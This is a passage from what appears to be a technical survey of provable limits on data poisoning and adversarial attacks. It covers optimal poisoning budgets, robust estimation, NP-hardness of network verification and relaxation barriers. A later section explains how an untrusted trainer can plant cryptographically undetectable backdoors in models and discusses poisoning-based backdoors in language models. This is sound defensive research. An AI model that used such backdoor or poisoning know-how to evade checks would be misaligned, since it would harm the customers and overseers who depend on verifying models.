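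For example, suppose 100 clean numbers are all 0.40, the learner reports the mean, and the attacker appends numbers between 0 and 1 to move it to 0.50. On the clean data, the rival answer 0.40 has a total squared error of 0 and the target has 1. Appending a 1 helps the attacker most, because it adds 0.36 to the rival's error and only 0.25 to the target's. Each appended number therefore closes the gap by at most 0.11, so the attacker needs at least 1/0.11, which rounds up to 10 numbers. This lower bound rises toward 20 as the rival answer gets closer to 0.50. Appending 20 ones does move the mean to 0.50, so 20 is optimal.

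The table compares the number of points the attack used against support vector machines with the proven minimum needed to produce the same model. Adult is a census data set, and the attacker wants the model to classify a group of low-income people as high-income.

| Data set | Goal | Points used | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Misclassify the first group | 1,866 | 1,667 |
| Adult | Misclassify the second group | 2,097 | 1,831 |
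| MNIST-1-7 | 5% test error | 1,737 | 874 |
| MNIST-1-7 | 15% test error | 6,192 | 4,904 |
| Dogfish | 10% test error | 32 | 15 |
| Dogfish | 30% test error | 169 | 83 |

The attack is close to optimal on Adult, but on Dogfish another attack might need only half as many points. Each minimum applies to one target model, which Suya and colleagues chose with a heuristic, so a different model with the same test error might take fewer points to reach. For logistic regression, they could not compute a valid minimum because finding the largest difference in loss is no longer a convex problem.

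In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) ask when an attacker can reach a target model at all. The gradient on the poison has to cancel the gradient on the clean data. In linear regression with no limit on the values, a single point can cancel any gradient. For example, adding (1, −101) to the three clean points above changes the slope from 1 to −1.

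Logistic regression is harder to control. Suppose the target misclassifies every clean example with a margin of −1. Scaling up all its weights slightly then raises the loss on each clean example at a rate of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.731. For the target to minimise the training loss, the poisoned points must offset this rise exactly. A correctly classified poisoned point with margin m offsets m/(1 + eᵐ), which is never more than 0.278, however extreme its features are. The attacker therefore needs at least 0.731/0.278, or about 2.6, poisoned points for every clean one.

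Lu and colleagues prove that this kind of threshold is exact for linear classifiers with two classes and no limit on the features, meaning that some poison produces the target above the threshold and none does below it. For neural networks, exceeding the threshold is necessary to produce the target but may not be enough.

An attacker can do a lot of damage without reaching a particular target. If the target above had weights one tenth as long, it would make the same mistakes but require only 0.19 poisoned points per clean one. Lu and colleagues chose a target that lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on handwritten digits by 71 percentage points, and estimated its threshold at 1.15 poisoned points per clean one. With only 0.03 poisoned points per clean one, their attack still lowered accuracy by 23 points, or by 11 when the poisoned features had to stay within the clean data's range.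 Finding the worst-case damage would require comparing all the models an attacker can reach.

### Training, attack and test in one problem

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, do not need a target model. They write the attack, the training and the test as a single mixed-integer program, which contains:

- a yes-or-no unknown for whether the attacker changes each training example, along with its new features or label
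- the model's weights after every training step, and a yes-or-no unknown for whether each example affects that step
- a yes-or-no unknown for the model's prediction on each test example.

The solver then maximises the number of test errors or another measure of damage. Some constraints are quadratic, because the weights depend on the poison and the program multiplies them by the features. When Tjeng and colleagues certified a trained network, the constraints were linear because the weights were fixed.

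Because the program contains the training steps themselves, training does not have to reach a minimum. But the result depends on the initial weights and the order in which training processes the examples, both of which developers usually choose at random. Sosnin and colleagues fix both and assume that the attacker knows them. A poisoned example must also take the original's place in the order. The certificate therefore applies to one random seed, and a developer who reshuffles the data needs a new certificate.

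They tested the method on three small problems with linear models, giving the solver one hour for each:

| Data set | Training examples | Test examples | Task | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 | 20 | Tell two species of flower apart | Replace up to 8 examples |
| Diabetes | 320 | 89 | Predict the progression of the disease | Change up to 50 labels by up to 0.5 |
| Halfmoons | 100 | 40 | Separate two artificial classes | Flip labels |

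The Halfmoons classes cannot be separated by a straight line, so the linear model received nine features computed from the original two. On Diabetes, the attacker aimed to keep the training loss high throughout. The optimal attack made the loss swing up and down so that training never settled.

On Halfmoons, the solver proved an attack optimal within the hour only when fewer than six labels were flipped. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 labels out of 100, and about 17 trillion ways to choose 10. If retraining the model took a millisecond, trying every set of 5 would take about 21 hours, and trying every set of 10 would take about 550 years.

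Branch and bound, which found the best records to falsify in the earlier example, avoids most of this work. Suppose the best five flips found so far cause 12 test errors, and the relaxed maximum with label 1 flipped is 12.7. Since errors come in whole numbers, no set that includes label 1 can cause more than 12, so the solver can discard all 3,764,376 such sets without retraining on any of them.

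This works only if the relaxed maximum is close to the true one. Here the relaxation lets the attacker flip fractions of labels, such as a tenth of each of 50 labels. Sosnin and colleagues attribute the failure at six or more flips to relaxations that weaken as the budget grows. The solver can then discard fewer branches, so it runs out of time before the gap closes.

Part of the weakness comes from the ranges the program assumes for each quantity. Formulas like the one for the ReLU need a lower and an upper limit, and uncertainty about the weights widens the range between them with every training step. Sosnin and colleagues narrow the ranges by solving smaller problems first. When the attacker can replace whole examples, they also model the replacements separately, so the clean examples keep their narrow ranges.

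On Iris, these changes brought the upper bound down faster but hardly helped to find better attacks. A local search, added to find better attacks, swaps a few poisoned examples for clean ones and retrains many models in parallel. Together with the earlier changes, it greatly reduced the time needed to prove an attack optimal. When the budget is very small, such as four or fewer label flips, the local search can also prove optimality by trying every set of flips.

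The upper bound can be useful even without a proof of optimality. On all three data sets, existing methods that bound the effect of poisoning step by step through training gave only trivial guarantees, such as a certified accuracy of 0%. The new program starts from the same ranges as those methods, so its certificate is never weaker than theirs, even if the solver stops early.

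## How much damage must every learner accept?

Sosnin and colleagues' proof that a poisoning attack is optimal covers one learner with one random seed, so the developer could respond by choosing a different learner. Some limits hold for every learner, including deep networks. One can prove such a limit by finding two situations that call for different answers and showing that an attacker can make both produce the same data. Any learner then gives the same answer in both situations, so it is wrong in at least one.

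### Contaminated measurements

In the classic example from statistics, someone estimates the centre of a normal distribution from measurements, but an attacker may choose the source of a share v of them. The values have no upper limit, so the attacker can move the mean of the measurements as far as he likes.

The median is much harder to move. Suppose 900 of 1,000 measurements are clean and the attacker makes the other 100 extremely large. The median is then roughly the 500th smallest of the 900 clean measurements. About 55.6% of the clean distribution lies below that point, so it is only about 0.14 standard deviations above the true centre. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, a set of lecture slides, gives the median's largest possible bias in very large samples as

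Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − v)))

standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The bias is at most 0.07 for v = 5% and 0.43 for v = 25%, and has no limit at 50%.

No estimator can guarantee an error below 0.14 when 10% of the data is contaminated. Suppose two normal curves, one centred at 0 and the other at 0.28, are both scaled down to 90% of their height. Their upper outline follows the first curve up to 0.14 and the second from there on. The area under this outline is 1, so it is itself a possible distribution of the measurements. It never falls below either curve, so it could consist of 90% clean data centred at 0 plus 10% contamination, or 90% clean data centred at 0.28 plus 10% different contamination. The measurements have the same distribution in both cases, so even unlimited data can't show which centre is correct, and no single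 estimate is closer than 0.14 to both.

Peter Huber proved in 1964 that the median is optimal in this sense. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) states the result for translation-equivariant estimators, meaning that adding a constant to every measurement adds the same constant to the estimate. This condition excludes rules such as "always answer 0", which has no bias if the true centre is 0. The result concerns only bias in very large samples, and it assumes the attacker cannot choose which clean measurements to remove. An attacker who could replace any 10% of the measurements could move the median by 0.25 standard deviations by replacing measurements below the centre with very large ones.

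The median is also less precise than the mean when nobody attacks, with a variance about 57% higher in large samples of clean normal data. Huber therefore also looked for the estimator with the lowest worst-case variance, assuming symmetric contamination, which causes no bias. The optimal estimator treats measurements near the centre as the mean does, but gives any measurement more than k standard deviations away only as much influence as one at exactly k. For 10% contamination, k is about 1.14. This estimator forms a saddle point with a distribution that is normal in the middle with heavier tails.

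If the contamination is not symmetric, more data can make the conclusions worse. Fraiman and colleagues simulated samples with 10% contamination at 4 standard deviations above the centre, and computed ordinary 95% confidence intervals using an estimator of Huber's second type. With 20 measurements, 91% of the intervals contained the true centre. With 200, only 39% did, because the intervals were narrower but the bias remained. Intervals that allow for the worst contamination have to be wider. With 10% contamination and a known standard deviation, the intervals Fraiman and colleagues designed for this purpose extend 0.62 standard deviations on each side of the estimate for 20 measurements and 0.24 for 500.

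### Malicious training examples

A similar limit applies to classifiers. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li study a learner that requests training examples one at a time. Each time, with probability v, an attacker supplies any example he likes instead. The attacker knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li prove that no learner can guarantee an error below v/(1 − v), which is about 11% for v = 10%.

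Their proof needs only four inputs and two possible rules. Here the inputs are types of message:

| Type of message | Label under rule 1 | Label under rule 2 | Share of its class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | spam | legitimate | 1/9 |
| B | spam | spam | 8/9 |
| C | legitimate | spam | 1/9 |
| D | legitimate | legitimate | 8/9 |

If rule 1 is correct, genuine spam is one ninth type A and eight ninths type B. The attacker controls 10% of the spam examples and makes them all type C. The learner then sees spam that is 10% A, 80% B and 10% C. If rule 2 is correct, the attacker supplies type A instead, and the learner sees the same mixture. He corrupts the legitimate examples in the same way, so they are always 10% A, 80% D and 10% C.

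The learner therefore cannot determine which rule is correct. Whatever labels it gives types A and C, it misclassifies a ninth of the spam or a ninth of the legitimate messages under at least one of the rules. Guessing may produce a lower error by chance, but the learner cannot guarantee one.

The ratio v/(1 − v) is the number of malicious examples per clean one. It was also the upper limit on how far an attacker could move the centre of Kloft and Laskov's detector.

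The limit holds for the worst-case source of data, and easier data can allow a much lower error. On handwritten ones and sevens, for example, Steinhardt and colleagues' oracle filters kept the certified error to 7% even at a ratio of 30%.

Random mistakes do far less harm than malicious ones. Kearns and Li cite a result by Angluin and Laird that, for some families of rules, a learner can tolerate random label flips at any rate below one half. Most copies of each message still carry the right label, so a learner with enough data can find the rule.

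The malicious limit is close to what learners can achieve. For a finite family of rules, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples guarantees an error below any target greater than 4v, given enough data. With 10% malicious examples, the lowest error that can be guaranteed is therefore between about 11% and 40%. Learners also need more data as the malicious share approaches the highest tolerable one. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the required number of examples grows at least in proportion to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two shares.

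A learner that sees examples of only one class is more vulnerable. Suppose one of eleven inputs is negative, and each of the other ten makes up 1% of the positive examples. An attacker who supplies just under 1% of the examples can make the negative input appear as often as each of the others. A learner that sees only positives then cannot tell which of the eleven is negative, so it cannot reliably keep its error below 10% on both classes.

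### When the attacker knows the next input

An attacker can do more damage if he knows which input the model will classify. Suppose a filter must learn which of 20 unrelated senders are spammers. Each sender accounts for 1% of the messages, and the rest are easy to label. An attacker who can replace 0.6% of the training examples can reverse the labels on half of one sender's messages, so the learner can only guess about that sender. If he has to poison the data without knowing who will send the next message, this adds about 0.5 percentage points to the error. If he knows who will send it, he can poison that sender's examples. The learner then has to guess whenever a message comes from any of the 20 senders, which is 20% of the time, and it gets half of those messages wrong, for an error of 10%.

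Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that, for every class of rules containing one that is always correct, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is proportional to d·v. Here v is the share of examples the attacker can replace, and d is the VC dimension, which measures the number of things to be learned. It is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible combination. For straight-line classifiers in the plane, d is 3.

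The lower bound comes from a data source on which every learner has an error of at least a constant times d·v, up to a cap of 1%, even if the learner uses random numbers that the attacker cannot see. A partition-and-vote defence, which trains models on separate parts of the data and has them vote, achieves the matching upper bound. The two constants are far apart, so the result does not give an exact percentage for a particular problem.

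If no rule in the class is always correct, then for any learner that uses no randomness, there is some data source on which a targeted attacker can force at least about twice the error of the best rule. With enough data, the attacker can do this by poisoning even a very small share of it. Hanneke and colleagues left open whether randomness helps, and *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) takes up that question.

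### The lethal dose conjecture

The VC dimension describes a whole class of rules, but some inputs are easier to learn to label than others. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit for each input. They conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to label the input accurately, no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. For N = 50,000 and n = 500, the limit would be on the order of 100 poisoned examples. If more than one in n examples is poisoned, a random sample of n, just enough to learn from, will typically contain some poison.

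They offer proofs for three kinds of problem:

- There are k groups of inputs and k labels, and the learner has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes on the order of k clean examples, and poisoning a share on the order of 1/k defeats any defence.
- There are m inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise them. Here the two quantities are of order m and 1/m.
- Each of k classes follows a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. Here the learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ examples and the attacker needs a share on the order of Δ/k, where Δ is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the input is almost equally far from the two nearest class centres.

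All three proofs cover only certain kinds of learners. In the problem with k groups, for example, swapping two labels throughout the training data must swap the same labels in the learner's predictions. This excludes a learner that always gives the same label and so can't be poisoned.

A more general argument starts with two possible data sources that differ by 1% in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. A learner needs at least 50 examples to identify the source correctly 75% of the time. An attacker can make 10,000 examples from one source indistinguishable from examples from the other by changing 100 of them on average.

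However, the learner may need far more than this minimum, in which case the conjectured dose is too low. Suppose all training examples are copies of one input, 51% with one label and 49% with the other, and the learner has to find the more common label. Being right 90% of the time takes about n = 4,100 examples. With N = 1,000,000 examples, N/n is only about 240, but the attacker has to change about 10,000 labels to reverse the majority. The ratio between these two numbers grows without limit as the split approaches 50:50, so the conjecture seems to need a condition that excludes very noisy labels. The proof for Gaussian classes has a similar gap, because it gives only a minimum for n.

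Where the conjecture does hold, partition-and-vote defences built on the most efficient learner are optimal up to a constant factor.

### Test inputs that can collide

A test-time attacker can also create inputs that no classifier can tell apart. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) consider pairs of inputs with different labels. If the attacker can move both inputs in a pair to the same point, every classifier gets at most one of them right.

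Suppose the data consist of four equally likely numbers. Those at 0 and 3 belong to class +, and those at 1.5 and 6 to class −. An attacker with a budget of 1 can move 0 and 1.5 to 0.75, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%. He can also make 1.5 and 3 collide, but this does not raise the bound, because misclassifying 1.5 resolves both conflicts. A classifier that predicts + below 4.5 and − above it misclassifies only 1.5, so 25% is the lowest possible robust error. The result changes with the budget:

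| Budget | Inputs that can collide | Lowest possible robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | none | 0% |
| 0.75 to just below 1.5 | 0 with 1.5, and 1.5 with 3 | 25% |
| 1.5 or more | also 3 with 6 | 50% |

With a budget of 1.5, the attacker can form two separate pairs, 0 with 1.5 and 3 with 6, and every classifier loses at least one input from each. For two classes and equally likely inputs, the largest number of separate pairs always equals the smallest number of inputs a classifier can lose. The matching algorithm that Yang and colleagues used for pruning finds both.

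When inputs have different probabilities or vary continuously, the pairing becomes an optimal transport problem. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) shows that the lowest robust error depends on how much probability must move farther than twice the attack budget to turn one class's distribution into the other's. If the classes are equally common and the smallest fraction that must move that far is C, the lowest robust error is (1 − C)/2. In the example with a budget of 1, half of class + can move within the allowed distance, so C is 0.5 and the error is 25%. The saddle point for two Gaussian classes is another case of this result.

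### More than two classes

With three classes, the lowest possible robust error no longer depends only on which pairs of inputs an attacker can make collide. Suppose three equally likely inputs, each from a different class, lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1.9. An attacker with an l2 budget of 1 can move any two of them to the same point, but not all three. A classifier with fixed labels can protect only one input, so its robust error is 2/3. Tossing a coin between the two possible labels wherever two inputs can collide lowers the error to 1/2. With a budget of 1.1, the attacker can move all three inputs to the centre of the triangle, and no classifier has a robust error below 2/3.

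*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) solves the general problem as a linear program. The program assigns each example a probability that the classifier labels it correctly under attack, and maximises the average of these probabilities. If the attacker can move a group of examples from different classes to the same point, their probabilities can add up to at most 1. The program's dual gives an optimal attack. If the classifier must be deterministic, finding the best one is as hard as pruning with three or more classes.

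With ten classes of images, the number of groups grows too fast to compute the robust error exactly. Dai and colleagues instead compute a lower bound from groups of up to four examples and an upper bound from a classifier with fixed labels. The two bounds are nearly equal for small l2 budgets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they found 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four at a budget of 3, but including these groups did not change the lower bound computed from pairs alone.

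### How far networks are from the bound

Trained networks do much worse than these limits. The table compares the limits with the best certified models that Dai and colleagues found on a public leaderboard:

| Data | l2 budget | Certified robust error of the best model | Lower bound for any classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.52 | 27% | 0% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.0 | 44% | 0% |
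| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | 0% |

Loose certificates could explain part of the difference. But Dai and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained networks, and on three classes of CIFAR-10 the error was still around 60% at a budget for which the optimum is close to zero. A better attack could only increase this difference. Larger networks narrowed the difference slightly for small budgets and not at all for large ones.

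These comparisons do not show that a network could reach zero robust error on new images. Dai and colleagues compute the optimum for a fixed set of training images, and a bound of zero requires only that images of different classes are more than twice the budget apart. A 1-NN classifier that stores those images then has no robust error on them, but this guarantee, like the one for pruning, does not extend to new images.

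The lowest possible robust error on a sample can also be far below the lowest on the distribution it came from. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes, every classifier has a robust error of at least 6.7%. If the inputs have 1,000 features, two random inputs are typically about 45 apart, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can make them collide only if they are within 1 of each other. A sample of any realistic size would contain no such pair, so the bound computed from it would be zero. On average, the lowest robust error on a sample is no higher than the lowest on the full distribution, so a bound computed from a sample tends to overstate what defenders can achieve.

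Reaching a limit may also take too much computation, even with enough data. Kearns and Li examine monomials, rules such as "flag a message if it contains all of these words". They prove that a fast learner that outputs a monomial and tolerates nearly the optimal share of malicious examples would yield a better approximation for set cover, a standard optimisation problem, than the best one known. They took this to suggest that fast learners may tolerate considerably fewer malicious examples than the statistical limit allows. For rules that depend only on how many yes-or-no features are present, however, they give a fast algorithm that tolerates the optimal share.

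## Why do these proofs not extend to deep networks?

The limits that hold for every learner are little help in determining the worst attack on a particular network. For simpler models, researchers found the worst attack by using a formula, solving a manageable number of easy problems, or solving a relaxation that was nearly exact. None of these methods works in general for deep networks.

### Easy cases, but too many of them

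A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the network is a linear function of its input, and the inputs that produce the pattern form a flat-sided convex region. An attacker could therefore search region by region, as with decision trees and nearest neighbours, by solving a linear program in each.

However, n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs, though not all of them need occur. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, each ReLU switches along a line, and 100 lines cut a plane into at most 5,051 regions, each with one pattern. If the same layer has 100 or more inputs, all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns (about 10³⁰) can occur.

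Adding layers also multiplies the regions, even when there is only one input. Take the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the result into another copy gives two peaks, and each further layer doubles the number of peaks. After 30 layers, 60 ReLUs produce about a billion linear pieces. The number of cases can therefore be large even when every layer is narrow, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that limiting the width cannot by itself make verification tractable.

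A small attack budget reduces the number of cases. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, sort the ReLUs into those that stay on for every permitted input, those that stay off, and those that could be either. Only the last group creates separate cases, so 20 such ReLUs create at most about a million.

### No fast method for every network

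Could a cleverer algorithm avoid checking the regions? Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argue that the problem is NP-hard for networks too. They start from the same kind of logical puzzle that Kantchelian and colleagues used for trees. For a clause such as "a or b or c", a small piece of network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This is 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The outputs for m clauses add up to m only if every clause is true, so finding an input with a total of m solves the puzzle.

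This works only if the inputs are close to 0 or 1. If every input could be 0.5, every clause in any puzzle would count as true. Katz and colleagues add extra ReLUs to rule out such values, but their condition as written also accepts 0.5. Their conclusion still stands, because *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also fills a gap in the other half of the argument, which is that a successful input is always short enough to check quickly.

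Approximating the answer is also hard. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to estimate the smallest successful l1 change to within a factor of about ln n for a network of n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, so a fast verifier could certify a distance of only 1 for some network of that size when the true distance is roughly 9.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating a network's highest output within any factor is NP-hard. Any such approximation would reveal whether the highest output is zero or positive, and even deciding that is hard. The paper also shows that searching all the regions is essentially the best general method, assuming that the logical puzzle above takes exponential time. The search takes time roughly proportional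 to n^(hd) for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons. Networks with very few inputs and layers are therefore tractable, but under the same assumption, the exponent for any general method must grow with both.

### Where relaxations lose precision

A fast verifier has to use a relaxation, which may be loose even for a very simple network. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1

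The output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each ReLU computes that both lie between 0 and 1, so it bounds f between −1 and 1. It doesn't use the fact that both ReLUs receive the same x.

The triangle relaxation keeps some of that information. If a ReLU's input x lies between a negative l and a positive u, its output y must satisfy

max(0, x) ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

Here the upper limit is (x + 1)/2. The permitted values of x and y form a triangle, which is tallest at x = 0, where y can be anything from 0 to 0.5. One ReLU could then be 0.5 and the other 0, so the verifier's bounds on f are −0.5 and 0.5. This range is half as wide, but the verifier still cannot certify that f is above −0.1. Splitting the problem at x = 0 would make the bounds exact, but the verifier would have to check two cases instead of one.

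In a deeper network, the verifier calculates each layer's range from the loose range of the layer before. Suppose the next layer multiplies f by 4, applies two identical ReLUs to the result, and subtracts one from the other. The verifier's range for 4f is −2 to 2, so its range for the output is −1 to 1. Each further layer of this kind doubles the range. After ten layers, the verifier's range is −256 to 256, although the true output is still 0.

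Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, asked whether better computation could fix this. They showed that many existing verifiers could do no better than the triangle, the best relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. They then computed this best case exactly in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows their results for networks that read handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each. The exact solver had up to an hour per problem.

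| Training | l∞ budget | Robust error proved by attacks | Upper bound from the exact solver | Upper bound from the best relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% |
| Against a relaxation | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% |

For the adversarially trained network, the true robust error is at most 34.4%, so at least 27 percentage points of the relaxation's 61.6% upper bound come from looseness. For the network trained against a relaxation, the solver finished and the relaxation was nearly exact. Andriushchenko and Hein saw the same effect in trees.

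The barrier applies only to relaxations that treat each ReLU separately in this way. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes this barrier with a tighter relaxation of single neurons. Other methods relax several neurons together, and in the example above they could use the fact that the two ReLUs are always equal. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) finds that these methods also face a convex barrier.

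Looseness also depends on how a network computes its function. A network with all weights at zero computes the same function as f, and even simple ranges are exact for it. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) therefore examines which functions have at least one network that a relaxation handles exactly. For functions of one input made of straight pieces, simple ranges are enough if the function is monotone (it never changes direction). The triangle relaxation can also handle convex functions. An exact network therefore exists for these functions, but training may not find it.

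### Training has no formula and no single answer

For poisoning, the proofs also depend on how the data determine the model. Steinhardt and colleagues did not need a formula for this because they could swap the order in which the attacker and learner move. They give an upper bound on the lowest training loss that any model can reach on the poisoned data. Training reaches that lowest loss when the loss is convex, but may not with a neural network.

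The argument fails even for a single ReLU. Suppose the model is ReLU(wx) and the training data are (1, 1) and (−1, 0.5). Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, repeatedly changes w in the direction that lowers the loss. If w starts out positive, it ends at 1 with a total squared error of 0.25. If it starts out negative, it ends at −0.5 with an error of 1, because every small change from there makes the fit worse. The model w = 1 gives a ceiling of 0.25, which the second run exceeds even without any poison. The inequality behind the swap still holds, but it no longer applies to the model that the developer gets.

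The two runs also produce different predictions, so an attack that is optimal against one may not be optimal against the other. Finding the best weights would remove this dependence on the starting point, but *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that training ReLU networks optimally is ∃ℝ-complete. This means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

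The mixed-integer program by Sosnin and colleagues, which follows training step by step, also covers networks with hidden layers. But it needs a new yes-or-no unknown for each ReLU every time the network processes an example. With 100 ReLUs, 100 training examples and ten passes through the data, there are 100,000 of these unknowns, and the program also has to multiply unknown weights by unknown outputs in every layer. Sosnin and colleagues mention a method that replaces the network with a kernel model and certifies the kernel model exactly, but the two models match exactly only if the network is infinitely wide.

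### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography adds another obstacle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company hides a backdoor, a mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly.

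"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two kinds of undetectability. The first applies when a customer can only submit inputs to a model and read its answers. In that case, the company that trained the model can put a backdoor in it, whatever type of model it is. If digital signatures are secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who inspects the model itself might still find the backdoor.

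The other result holds even if the customer sees all the weights and training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two learners. One is random Fourier features, a method that fits a linear model to randomly chosen waves computed from the input. The other is a network with one hidden layer of random ReLUs. The company follows the normal training procedure but tampers with the random numbers. Detecting the tampering would require solving problems that cryptographers and statisticians believe to be hard. The problem for the first learner involves lattices, and the one for the second involves a hidden pattern in random data.

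Such a backdoor limits what a verifier can certify. Suppose a training method always produces robust models, and a company can plant a backdoor of this kind in them. A sound and efficient verifier must reject the altered model, because every input to it has a successful attack. If the verifier accepted the honest model, it would distinguish the two, which is impossible by assumption. It must therefore almost always reject the honest model too, even though that model is robust.

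This argument does not cover an attacker who can only poison the data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the defender can also learn the secret rule that triggers a backdoor if the rule enters training only through the labels. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure to get a model that recognises the triggers. In experiments on four language models, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. However, the defender needs examples labelled as triggers or harmless inputs, which access to the weights does not provide.

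### Hard in the worst case

The hardness results rule out a fast method that works for every network, but a particular trained network may still be practical to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 300-ReLU networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. One property was that the system always reports no conflict when another aircraft is far enough away. Many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter, so the search was much smaller than 2³⁰⁰ cases.

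In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) tests whether networks are hard to verify only because of exact coincidences among their weights, by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 to every weight. Even then, no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The proof holds even for networks with one hidden layer. However, the starting network is still chosen to be hard to verify, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are.

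### Better dividing lines than simple and deep

Depth alone does not make a network hard to attack optimally. A network with 100 layers and no ReLUs is still a linear function of its input, so the dual-norm formula gives the optimal attack. But depth does make the training loss non-convex in the weights. In a network with two layers of one weight each, for example, the slope is the product of the weights. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a slope of 1, but their midpoint (0, 0) gives a slope of 0.

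Shallow models can also be hard to analyse. Tree ensembles have too many combinations of leaves to check them all, and random Fourier features can hide a backdoor even though the final step of training is an ordinary linear fit.

Convexity is a more reliable sign that an optimal attack is easy to compute, but only for attacks that lower the score. Soltanalian describes a network with one hidden layer that resembles the earlier polynomial example with dots and lines. It computes the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the joined pairs, using two ReLUs for each line, and this score is convex in the input. Maximising it when every input lies between 0 and 1 is again the NP-hard maximum cut problem, but minimising it within a permitted box takes only a linear program. The network therefore allows fast, exact certificates against attacks that lower the score but not, in general, against attacks that raise it.

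Without convexity, an exact answer is still possible if there are few cases, as for a single tree, a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, or a larger network with few undecided ReLUs. For poisoning, the effect of the data on the model must also be tractable, through a formula as for the mean, or through a convex loss that training actually minimises. A model can meet the conditions for one kind of proof and not the other:

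| Model | Worst change to an input | Effect of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with a convex loss | formula | convex problem |
| Deep network without ReLUs | formula | no convex problem in the weights |
| Single decision tree | one easy problem per leaf | one example can change every question |
| 1-nearest neighbour | one convex problem per opposing point | direct count of votes |
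| Large ReLU network | possibly too many cases | depends on the seed and the order of the data |

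## What can be proved about a deep network?

There is probably no fast method that certifies every deep network, but developers can still obtain certificates by analysing the network as it is, which will leave some questions open, or by building a system around the network that is easier to analyse. Both approaches exist for test-time attacks and for poisoning.

### Branch and bound with straight lines

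A leading verifier for trained networks, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines branch and bound with a relaxation that is very quick to compute. The relaxation encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines, so the network's output lies between two linear functions of the input. A formula then gives the extreme values of those functions within the attacker's budget.

Take the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, whose output is always 0. On this range, the line (x + 1)/2 lies above the ReLU, and the line αx lies below it for any α between 0 and 1. Using the upper line for the first ReLU and the lower line for the second gives

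f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx

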